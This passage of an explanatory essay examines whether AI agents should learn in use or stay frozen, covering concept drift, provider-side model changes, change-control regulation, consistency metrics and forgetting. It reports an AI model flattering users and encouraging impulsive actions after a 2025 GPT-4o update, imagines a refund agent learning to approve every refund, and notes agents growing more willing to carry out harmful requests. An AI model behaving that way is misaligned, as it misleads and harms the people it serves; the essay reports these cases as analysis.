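Notes are the easiest kind of learning to control, but they may not be enough on their own. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, agree that companies were right to start with notes, which they can audit and reverse. But the paper calls an agent that learns only this way a "frozen novice", because it begins each session with the same weights and, without its notes, is no more competent than on its first day.

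They also prove that learning from notes can take many more examples than training. Suppose the shop recognises k circumstances, such as a gift, a sale item or an overseas delivery, and each claim combines two of them. There are N = k(k − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs. The agent has notes on n of these pairs and always handles them correctly. On the other pairs, the model has to reason from notes about different cases, and it is right in at most a share a of them. Its overall accuracy is then at most:

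n ÷ N + (1 − n ÷ N) × a

To reach a target accuracy g, the agent needs notes on at least N × (g − a) ÷ (1 − a) pairs. With 20 circumstances there are 190 pairs, so if a is 60% and the target is 90%, the agent needs notes on 143 of them. With 40 circumstances it needs notes on 585, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of circumstances. Training can need far fewer examples if the correct answers follow a simple pattern, because the number of examples then depends on how complex the pattern is, not the number of pairs.

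The proof applies only when the model can't reach the target by reasoning from its notes. If somebody writes the general rule into the prompt and the model follows it, training has no advantage. Xu and colleagues haven't tested their argument on leading models with equal computing budgets, and in the earlier experiments they cite, notes worked better for some tasks and training for others. A shop can still test its own agent on combinations that the notes don't cover. If the agent does well, the shop has little reason to change the weights and take on risks that are harder to reverse.

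### Why a frozen agent can get worse

A frozen agent stays the same while its work changes. Let x be a claim with all its details and y the correct decision on it. Concept drift is a change over time in their joint distribution, which means in how often each combination of claim and correct decision occurs:

Pₜ(x, y) ≠ Pₛ(x, y) for two times t and s

The joint distribution is the product of P(x), which describes which claims arrive, and P(y | x), which describes the correct decision for a given claim. Either can change, but some writers use "concept drift" only for changes in P(y | x).

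Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 on 1 July, but nobody updates the agent. A claim made 20 days after delivery was valid in June and is invalid in July, so P(y | x) has changed. Claims made between day 15 and day 30 make up 12% of the total. In June the agent should have paid these claims, and it paid 90% of them. It also handled 90% of the other claims correctly. In July it should refuse the day 15 to 30 claims, but it still pays 90% of them and refuses only 10%. Its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 80%.

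A change in P(x) can also lower accuracy. If the agent handles 60% of gift claims and 94% of other claims correctly, its overall accuracy will be about 92% when gifts make up 5% of claims. After Christmas, when gifts make up 25%, its accuracy will fall to about 86%, though neither the policy nor the agent has changed.

The shop's saved tests may not reveal either problem. If the shop reruns 200 claims from the spring and compares the results with the decisions that were correct then, the agent will still score about 90%. The FAA deals with changed operating conditions by requiring developers to consider the full range of conditions beforehand and by monitoring systems in service. The shop can do the equivalent by updating the test answers whenever the policy changes and checking a sample of current claims.

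Drift in the work is the strongest reason to let an agent learn, but learning doesn't always help it adapt. By July, the refund agent may have hundreds of notes about paying claims on day 20 and only one about the new policy, so its searches may keep returning the old notes. A frozen agent that reads the return period from a single line of its instructions needs only a one-word correction.

### When the provider changes the model

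A shop can freeze its instructions, tools and memory and still depend on a model that another company changes.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

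The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

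This incident counts against both views. Training on thumbs-up ratings was a form of learning from use, and the model learnt the wrong behaviour from it. A refund agent that learnt from customers' thanks might learn to approve every refund. But OpenAI had tested a frozen version before releasing it, as supporters of freezing recommend, and the tests missed a fault they weren't designed to find.

Answers can also get worse when the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in the servers and software that ran its Claude models:

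- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.
- A wrong setting sometimes made unsuitable tokens very probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
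- A fault in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the hardware, could remove the most probable token from consideration. It did so only at certain batch sizes, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic took weeks to find the causes because users' reports looked like ordinary variation. Its tests were too noisy to show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

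In April 2026 Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the faults lay in the program around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding agent, Claude Code, to make it faster. A bug also deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, so the agent no longer had access to its reasons for previous steps. Finally, Anthropic had instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls. That instruction passed several weeks of internal testing, but it lowered scores by 3% on one test in a broader set run later.

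| Change | What the provider altered | New weights? | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Training rewards | Yes | 24–29 April 2025 |
| Misrouted requests | Choice of server | No | 5 August to mid-September 2025 |
| Wrong characters | Server setting | No | 25 August to 2 September 2025 |
| Dropped tokens | Code that selects tokens | No | Late August to 12 September 2025 |
| Less reasoning | Default setting | No | 4 March to 7 April 2026 |
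| Deleted reasoning | Agent program | No | 26 March to 10 April 2026 |
| Word limits | Standing instructions | No | 16–20 April 2026 |

Six of these seven changes did not alter the model's weights, so an operator who checks only which model is in use would have missed most of them. The 2026 problems affected companies that built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for making agents, but not those that connected their own agent programs directly to Claude.

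Requesting an exact model version, where the provider offers one, protects against updates like the one to GPT-4o, but it wouldn't have prevented the routing error. A model's name is less precise than a version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT received a new GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August 2026, while OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, kept the July version under the same name. A company can avoid providers' changes by running an open-weight model on its own servers, but then it has to find and fix faults like Anthropic's on its own.

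### Approving changes before they happen

Regulators have a compromise for products that need to improve after approval. The developer describes a limited set of future changes and how it will test them, and the regulator approves this plan together with the product. The developer can then make those changes without seeking approval again.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses this approach for medical devices that contain AI. According to the FDA (2024), Congress provided the legal basis in December 2022. The agency published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. It issued another final version under the same title in August 2025. The guidance makes non-binding recommendations and divides a plan into three parts, which the table illustrates with an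 invented plan for the refund agent.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes that the developer intends to make | The agent may add notes about couriers and products. It may not change the $100 limit, the identity check or the return period. |
| Modification protocol | How the developer will develop, test and introduce each change | New notes stay inactive until Sunday, when the shop tests them on 200 current claims. It activates them if the agent handles at least 172 correctly. |
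| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes | Notes could lead to unfair treatment of customers who use one courier. The shop compares refusal rates by courier and can restore the previous week's notes. |

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the guidance, stress that a manufacturer must implement the changes exactly as planned. Other changes can still require a new application.

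The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in stages, has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A shop's refund agent is probably not one of them. Providers must have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification". According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes in a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined the changes and their effect on performance at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, makes clear that this covers systems that adapt automatically.

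Aviation has no equivalent yet. The FAA (2024) roadmap, first released that August, suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for continuous monitoring or repeated certification. As of 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no draft policies. A developer can update a learned system while it is not operating, but each version needs its own safety assurance, which limits how often the developer can update it.

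Advance approval suits changes that a developer can describe, such as retraining a scanner's software on images from a new machine. It suits a general-purpose agent less well, because nobody can list every note the agent might write. Under its plan, the shop instead limits what the notes can affect and tests them before use, so the agent learns within a week rather than immediately.

Small approved changes can also add up. If each weekly update makes the agent slightly worse and the shop compares each version only with the previous one, chance variation can hide every step of the decline. Comparing every version with the original as well would eventually reveal the decline. Another precaution, drawn from the GPT-4o update, is to test changes in combination even if each has passed separately.

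### What the choice depends on

Much of this disagreement comes down to facts that an operator can check for a particular agent.

Whether to freeze an agent depends partly on how quickly the correct answers change compared with the time needed to test a release. A return policy that changes twice a year, with notice, gives the shop plenty of time to update a frozen agent. If couriers change their practices every few days and testing takes a month, a frozen agent will always work from old information.

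An agent can learn the right lessons only if it receives reliable evidence of its mistakes, however well it stores them. A colleague who investigates a claim and overturns the agent's decision provides good evidence. Customer satisfaction is unreliable evidence because people are also pleased to receive refunds they aren't owed.

Comparing the agent with a copy whose memory has been reset can show whether experience improves later decisions, including decisions on claims unrelated to the lesson. Researchers have found both gains and losses.

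Whether the shop should let its agent keep learning depends partly on how much damage a bad lesson could cause before someone found it, and whether the shop could repair that damage. If the agent learns a clumsy way of greeting customers, an employee can delete the note the following week, but deleting a note won't recover money the agent has already lost by learning to send refunds to any bank account named in a message.

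## Does repeatable behaviour make an agent reliable?

Repeatable behaviour does not by itself make an agent reliable. A repeatable agent can repeat a mistake, like the refund agent that misreads 03/04, and an agent can reach the right result by a different route each time. Companies that freeze an agent, or pay for exact repetition, usually want an agent they can depend on, and repeatability doesn't guarantee that.

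Several researchers have found that agents that behave consistently from run to run also succeed more often. Consistency may help them succeed, or easy tasks may make both consistency and success more likely.

### A better score for the same service

Agents C and D, which the shop compared earlier, both handle 90% of claims correctly, but C's failures are scattered and D always fails on the same tenth of claims. Their outcome-consistency scores, which Rabanser and colleagues calculate as (2p − 1)² from each task's success rate p and average over the tasks, are very different:

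Agent C: (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64

Agent D: 0.9 × (2 × 1 − 1)² + 0.1 × (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1

With only five runs per task, chance pushes C's measured score up to about 0.71 on average.

Rabanser and colleagues consider an agent like D safer to deploy because its failures are easier to guard against. But the shop could also raise C's score from 0.64 to 1 by running it on a deterministic server with a fixed seed. Each claim would then always succeed or always fail, but about a tenth would still fail, so customers would get the same service as before. Those failures would have nothing in common, so the shop couldn't pick them out in advance, and a customer who reworded a message might turn a success into a failure.

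An agent that always fails also scores 1 for outcome consistency. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where Rabanser's team publishes its results, the least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.80 for consistency, while another succeeds on 71.1% and scores 0.71. The team wanted the score to be independent of accuracy, so it means little unless the accuracy is shown beside it.

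### Same tools, different details

In Yagubyan's 1,140 runs of office tasks, the sequence of tools that agents used was more consistent between runs (0.87) than the details they passed to those tools (0.69). To score the details, Yagubyan compared two runs at each step, divided the number of details they shared by the number of distinct details across both, and averaged the results over the steps.

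Here are three invented runs of the refund agent on one claim:

| | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Look up order 1182 | Refund order 1182, $40, reason "damaged" |
| Run 2 | Look up order 1182 | Refund order 1182, $40, reason "arrived broken" |
| Run 3 | Look up order 1182 | Refund order 1182, $400, reason "damaged" |

All three runs use the same tools in the same order, so every pair has a sequence similarity of 1. Runs 1 and 2 agree completely on the first call. On the second, they share two of four distinct details, the order number and the amount, which gives 0.5 for that call and an average of 0.75. Runs 1 and 3 also score 0.75, because they share the order number and the reason. The measure therefore gives a harmless change of wording the same weight as a $360 overpayment.

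Yagubyan then marked each run as correct if it called the required tools, filled in the key details acceptably and ended with a message that answered the request. Overall, 77.1% of runs were correct. In the half of model and task combinations with the highest sequence similarity, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the other half. Agreement on details had almost no relation to correctness (a correlation of 0.12, which could easily be chance).

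Yagubyan concludes that differences in details are harmless, but an average over all the details can't reveal the few that matter, as in the $400 refund example. Many differences surely are harmless, such as the phrasing of a search or the spelling "alice" for "Alice".

The result for tool sequences is also somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the marking scheme accounts for part of it. A run that skips a required tool fails for that reason, and the same omission makes it less similar to the other runs. The experiment was small, with three or four tasks of each type, and the models it tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now old.

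The tasks may have caused some of the pattern. Yagubyan included vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and sequence similarity was 0.79 on these, compared with 0.89 on clear requests. Clearer instructions might therefore improve consistency more than a different model would.

### When an agent disagrees with itself

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tried to separate the effect of difficulty. Four models each answered 200 general-knowledge questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Each question required an agent to search a small set of articles and combine facts from two of them. Mehta counted the different sequences of actions each model used on each question. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where it used one or two sequences and 41% to 65% where it used four or more.

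Agents search in more ways and give more wrong answers on hard questions, so Mehta repeated the comparison using only questions that the four models usually got right. The consistent cases were still more accurate by 16.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 11.2 for Llama 3.1 70B and 6.8 for GPT-5. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they were half a point less accurate. Difficulty therefore accounts for much of the original gap, and for Claude perhaps all of it.

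Disagreement between runs can still be a useful warning, whatever causes it. Mehta tried two ways of using three runs per question, either taking the majority answer or answering only when all three runs agreed. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct.

| Model | One run | Majority of three | Only if all three agree | Questions answered under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 53.8% |
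| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 87.8 | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 64.7% |

Voting helped so little because the runs often made the same mistake. An agent's first search largely determines which articles it reads, and runs that start with the same bad search tend to reach the same wrong answer. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, a model used at most two sequences and most of its answers were wrong. Such questions made up 61% of those on which Claude's majority answer was wrong, but only 25% for Llama, and Llama gained the most from voting. (Mehta estimates that about 30% of the consistent wrong answers to the hardest questions were really right, and that the marking program had rejected a variant such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".)

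Requiring agreement picks out questions for somebody else to handle, many of them hard, but it doesn't correct any answers. The shop could have its agent draft three decisions on each claim and pay only when all three match. At Mehta's rates, a person would have to handle 35% to 46% of the claims, and the shop would still pay out when the agent made the same mistake in all three drafts.

### Failing differently each time

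An agent can get the same result in every run and still behave inconsistently. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested agents that order tests, medication and referrals in a simulated hospital record system. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, attempted each of 50 tasks five times at each of two temperatures, for 1,000 runs in total. The researchers compared the orders the agents placed, as well as whether each run passed the benchmark.

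At a temperature of 0.7, for 43 tasks, Llama placed an order in at least one run, and its orders differed between runs for all 43. For 26 of these tasks, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. For 28, the code, value, medication or dose it recorded differed between runs.

The agent sent some orders to the wrong address on the record server. When the researchers sent an identical order to both the right and wrong addresses, the server accepted the first and rejected the second. The benchmark doesn't carry out orders. It returned a success message for every readable order, whatever its address, so the agent had no reason to try again.

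In 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs received the same verdict even though the agent's orders differed. An agent that fails all five runs gets an outcome-consistency score of 1, even if it ordered something different each time. A hospital would want to know how the failures differed, since a missing referral and a wrong dose harm patients in different ways and need different safeguards.

The study provides little evidence about competent agents. The two models passed only 18% to 31% of runs, depending on the temperature. Across the experiment, 38 tasks had orders that changed and a verdict that didn't, and 36 of them failed every time. In the other two, the orders differed only in the wording of a label.

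### Systematic and variable errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into a part that repeats and a part that varies. They use a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

For numerical answers, bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the fraction of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

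Suppose the correct refund on a claim is $40, and three agents each have two amounts they pay equally often.

| | Amounts paid | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent E | $50, $50 | $50 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Agent F | $30, $50 | $40 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Agent G | $40, $60 | $50 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

Agents E and F have the same total error, but different remedies work for them. Averaging several runs of F brings the refund close to $40, but averaging any number of E's runs still gives $50. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with OpenAI's o4-mini on difficult science questions. When they averaged the probabilities from a group of answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group's size and the bias stayed the same.

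Unlike averaging, fixing the seed would leave F's total error unchanged. F would always pay $30 on this claim or always pay $50, so its variance would fall to zero but its bias² would rise to 100. Repeating one randomly chosen answer turns variable error into systematic error, which is easier to investigate.

The researchers wanted to know whether very capable AI would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They took at least 30 answers per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. For programming, they recorded which of a problem's tests each attempt passed. (The multiple-choice version of the formula compares probabilities instead of amounts.)

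Variation accounted for a larger share of a model's errors when it reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length and compared the two halves. Variation accounted for a larger share of the errors in the longer answers, although their accuracy was similar. An agent that works for hours may therefore be harder to predict than its record on short tasks suggests, though the experiment doesn't show that length itself causes the variation.

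Larger models made fewer errors overall. In the Qwen3 family, the share of error due to variance fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. This share can rise while variance itself falls if bias falls faster, as it did in the larger models. For example, if a small model's error is 80 bias² plus 20 variance, and a large model's is 15 of each, the variance share rises from 20% to 50% even though variance falls from 20 to 15.

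Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only where they knew the right answer. They caution that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, systematic error could come to dominate as the model improves.

### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. They also used 26 tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, whose marking other researchers had verified. Each agent ran every task five times at temperature zero, or at the default temperature for reasoning models that don't let users set it. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data.

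The reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety is reported separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

This is partly because robustness scores have a maximum of 1. The score is accuracy under altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy. Most models already handled tool failures and format changes well, so those scores had little room to rise. Many still had trouble with rewording.

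Outcome consistency can fall as a model improves. If a model's chance of success on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0, and it returns to 0.64 only when the chance reaches 90%. A model that has just begun to solve hard tasks can therefore score lower on consistency than one that never solves them.

This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models can do a task in more ways, so their approach varies more. That would also affect the order of actions, which varied more than the choice of actions. For the shop, such variation matters only if some approaches are worse than others or an auditor needs the same steps every time.

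Recent models have also become better at estimating how often they succeed (calibration), but not consistently better at recognising which tasks they have failed (discrimination). Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination as the chance that an agent gave a higher confidence rating to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 80% of tasks and scores 0.80 for calibration but only 0.54 for discrimination.

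Discrimination can be useful even without calibration. Suppose an agent that succeeds on 90% of claims rates every success at 60% and every failure at 50%. Its ratings are far too low on average, but the shop could catch all the failures by sending every claim rated 50% to a person.

Comparing several runs of an agent may predict failure better than asking the agent how confident it is. Mehta tested both methods on three models, using the same kind of score. Disagreement between runs scored 0.65 to 0.74, and the models' own confidence ratings scored 0.48 to 0.55. However, running an agent several times takes more compute than asking it once about its confidence.

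In late November 2026 the tracker still covered the same 15 models. The newest were clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. According to the tracker, the researchers replaced an early version of the outcome-consistency formula after readers pointed out that it mistakenly gave zero to any task whose five runs weren't unanimous.

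### Will better models solve the problem?

An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and one with a 99% chance of success on every task already scores 0.96 for consistency. One could therefore argue that consistency will stop being a concern once agents are good enough. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but they expect the field to keep setting harder tasks as models improve.

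There is good evidence that newer models vary less on a given set of tasks. The best comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study that compared three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Each model attempted every task five times, with far more computation than benchmarks usually allow. With this much computation, newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Results in the fault-diagnosis test described earlier were also steadier with a stronger model.

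The experiment gave agents many chances to correct their mistakes, though. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and in half of the main experiment it was told after each one whether it was right. A refund agent usually gets one attempt, and the customer may be the first to notice a mistake.

Recent agents still vary a good deal on tasks near the limit of their ability. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026) repeated 50 tasks with several agents. The share of tasks whose result changed between runs ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet. The average across all tasks hardly changed because improvements and declines cancelled out. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026) tested many combinations of model and agent program on four tasks. In 42% of cases, a combination finished the task in some runs but not others.

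*AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent with the mid-range model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 test cases. The agent always passed 15, always failed one and gave mixed results on the other 16. But its overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. A better model would presumably pass many of those 16 every time, but then harder cases that GLM-5.1 has no chance of solving would become worth trying, and some of those would give mixed results too.

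Some variation between runs may have little to do with the model's ability. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested agents that answer questions using a scientific simulator. It attributes some consistent failures to a lack of ability, and some results that changed between runs to how agents searched the simulator's long output. A stronger model might help with those failures, while making the output easier to search might be enough to address the changing results.

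So the objection is probably right about any job that doesn't change. If refund claims stay as they are, for example, better models should handle more of them correctly every time. The objection is weaker for companies that give their agents harder work each time the models improve, and it doesn't help anyone decide which of today's agents to trust.

### Testing whether consistency causes success

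Most of this evidence comes from observing which agents or tasks happen to be consistent. Testing whether consistency causes success requires an experiment that changes consistency and measures the effect on the success rate.

Lowering the temperature is a rough way to do this. Mehta ran each of 20 questions five times. At temperature zero, Claude and Gemini took the same route every time, and their accuracy was the same as at 0.7 (85% for Claude and 75% for Gemini). In a separate test, GPT-4o gained nine points. In the hospital experiment, Qwen's orders varied on ten of 20 tasks at temperature 0.7 and on three at 0.05, while its pass rate moved only from 30% to 31%. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, temperature zero made DeepSWE-preview less successful without making its scores steadier.

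These results suggest that consistency alone doesn't make an agent succeed, but changing the temperature is a poor way to test this. Lowering it affects which tokens the model picks as well as how consistently it picks them across runs, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Instructions can also change how consistently a model behaves. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt that makes a model separate facts, assumptions and value judgements before it decides. In tests on everyday choices facing Korean students, the prompt made decisions more stable, though the paper explicitly makes no claim that they were better.

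A cleaner experiment would give the same refund claims to three versions of one agent, many times each, with the same model and temperature:

1. The first version chooses its own tools in every run.
2. The second has to follow one fixed sequence of tools for each claim. The researchers draw the sequence at random from the agent's own earlier runs on that claim, whether or not the run succeeded.
3. The third has to follow a sequence that an expert has checked for that claim.

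If following a routine helps in itself, the second version should do better than the first. If only the third does better, the benefit comes from choosing a good route, not from repeating an arbitrary one. Every version handles the same claims, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. The markers should look only at the final refund and any harm along the way, because giving credit for using particular tools would bring back the overlap in Yagubyan's scoring.

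As with Agent C, fixing a randomly chosen seed so that whole runs repeat exactly does not change the average success rate over many claims. To get more correct refunds, an operator has to improve the agent's decisions or catch the wrong ones before payment.

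## Do agents get better or worse as they accumulate experience?

In several experiments from 2026, agents that learned from past cases made better decisions over time. In others, they ended up less successful than copies with no memory of those cases. Some agents also became more willing to carry out harmful requests as they got better at their jobs.

### Measured gains

The largest improvement came from LifeSkill, a method that trains an agent's weights while it works. *Learning While Acting* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it with two small models on database queries, operating system tasks, and searches of a knowledge graph (a store of linked facts). The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

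| Tasks | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama with LifeSkill | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen with LifeSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 16 | 82 | 74 | 83 |
| Operating system | 44 | 64 | 50 | 65 |
| Knowledge graph | 27 | 32 | 22 | 38 |
| Average | 29 | 59 | 49 | 62 |

Most of Llama's gain came on database tasks, where Qwen, a model of similar size, scored 74% without any learning. So Llama was partly catching up to Qwen.

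When the agent fails a task, a second copy of the model writes a short lesson from the failure, and the agent tries again with the lesson in its prompt. A program checks whether the retry worked. The trainer then removes the lesson from the prompt and adjusts the weights so that the successful answer becomes more likely without it. In one case, the task was to find years in which a library's count of books "exceeds 5 but is fewer than 10", and the agent wrote a condition that included 5. The lesson was to use strict inequalities, and the retry succeeded.

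The scores therefore include the benefit of repeated attempts. Switching off the updates to the agent's own weights lowered accuracy by only three points on database tasks and four on operating-system tasks. The number of attempts mattered far more. Llama solved 25% of the database tasks with one candidate lesson per failure and one trial of it, compared with 82% with four lessons and four trials of each. A final test on tasks from earlier in the series gives better evidence of lasting improvement. Llama still solved 71% of the database tasks and 55% of the operating-system tasks, although it had practised on those same tasks.

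*Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improved an agent's notes without changing its weights. Each agent began with an empty memory and added notes after every session. Every eight to ten sessions in the two text-based environments, a second model took the recent notes and any older ones the agent had used, looked up the sessions they came from, and wrote a shorter set to replace them. The researchers trained this second model by rewarding it when agents using its notes succeeded. They also hid some of the notes at random, so that the reward was higher for notes the agent needed and lower for duplicates.

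| Success rate (%) | No memory | Mem0, a widely used memory system | Best rival | Auto-Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (science experiments in text) | 28.7 | 26.8 | 34.1 | 41.1 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 30.8 | 30.6 | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| WebArena (using websites) | 44.6 | 50.3 | 52.0 | 52.3 |

The second model trained only on ScienceWorld, so the gains elsewhere suggest it learned something general about writing notes. On WebArena, though, its lead over the best rivals is negligible. The results for Mem0 and several other systems show that storing experience may achieve nothing. On ScienceWorld, Mem0 accumulated about 90,000 tokens of notes, and the agent did slightly worse with them than with no notes. Auto-Dreamer's notes came to about 7,000 tokens.

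One ScienceWorld task was to put a living thing in the red box in the kitchen. The unedited notes described earlier versions of the task, with a blue box in the living room and a green box in the bathroom, and the agent failed. It succeeded with Auto-Dreamer's version, which contained an instruction to use whichever box and room the task named. Generalizing the notes did harm when the agent needed a specific detail. In an ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp, but the rewritten notes had replaced the locations of such objects with general advice about light sources, and the agent kept searching the wrong desk.

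The evidence from professional work is less clear. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 jobs from fields such as finance and engineering, each with five assignments that build on one another. It tested 17 combinations of model and agent program twice, and in the second run, agents received feedback on failed assignments and could submit again. The share of assignments completed rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points across the combinations. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, went from 42.2% to 47.7%.

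Agents could keep notes between jobs in both runs, so this gain measures the value of feedback and a second attempt, not of accumulated experience. The results also don't show that agents get worse as a job goes on. In the second run, the median pass rate was 62.5% for the first assignment and 8.3% for the fifth, but an agent reaches the fifth only by passing the first four. An agent with a steady 80% chance of passing each assignment would complete all five only 33% of the time.

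### How learning one task can damage another

Suppose the shop trains its refund agent's weights on claims about gift vouchers. The model also uses some of those weights for claims about damaged parcels, so changing them may make the agent worse at claims it used to handle well, which researchers call interference. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much damage one small training step does.

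Let R be the list of the model's weights before the step. The old loss, L(R), measures how badly the model does on its old tasks, with a higher number meaning worse answers. The vector g is the gradient of the loss on the new tasks, which records how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. To reduce it, the trainer moves the weights in the opposite direction, from R to R − ηg, where η is the step size. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its slope and curvature, gives the old loss after the step:

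L(R − ηg) ≈ L(R) − η × g₀′g + ½ × η² × g′Hg

Here g₀ is the gradient of the old loss, and the mark ′ turns a column of numbers into a row so that it can multiply another column. H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. If earlier training has already brought the old loss to a minimum, its slope is zero and the middle term disappears. The old loss then rises by approximately:

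½ × η² × g′Hg

For example, if a model has only two weights, and the old tasks depend heavily on the first and not at all on the second, H might have 10 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the step size is 0.1. If training on the new tasks changes both weights equally, g = (1, 1), then g′Hg = 10 × 1² + 0 × 1² = 10, and the old loss rises by ½ × 0.01 × 10 = 0.05. If it changes only the second weight, g = (0, 1), the update is of similar size, but g′Hg = 0 and the old tasks are unaffected because they don't depend on that weight.

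The damage also grows faster than the number of steps. Ten steps in the direction (1, 1) move the weights ten times as far as one step but raise the old loss by 5, a hundred times as much, if the curve keeps its shape over that distance. An agent that looks unharmed after one update may therefore be much worse after ten.

New training can also help with old tasks. If the model hasn't finished learning them, g₀ isn't zero, and the middle term lowers the old loss when g₀ and g point in roughly the same direction. An agent that learns to read courier records for claims about missing parcels will probably also get better at claims about late ones.

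The calculation applies to weights. Yu and colleagues use the same idea for notes, skills and workflows, but there it is only an analogy, because these have no gradients and can't be adjusted by small numerical amounts. As with weights, though, changing them for new cases can alter something that old cases depend on.

### Forgetting in all four places

Yu and colleagues looked for this damage in each of the four places where an agent can store a lesson. They let agents learn one kind of task, moved them on to another, and tested them again on the first.

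The clearest before-and-after comparison involves memory. Two models kept notes on solving mathematics problems in three topics, then added notes on geometry. Their average score on the original three topics fell from 83.9% to 81.6%. The models' weights hadn't changed, so the new notes must have either displaced useful old ones or drawn the models' attention away from them.

To reduce such losses, Yu and colleagues add a penalty to whatever the agent is trying to improve. It minimises:

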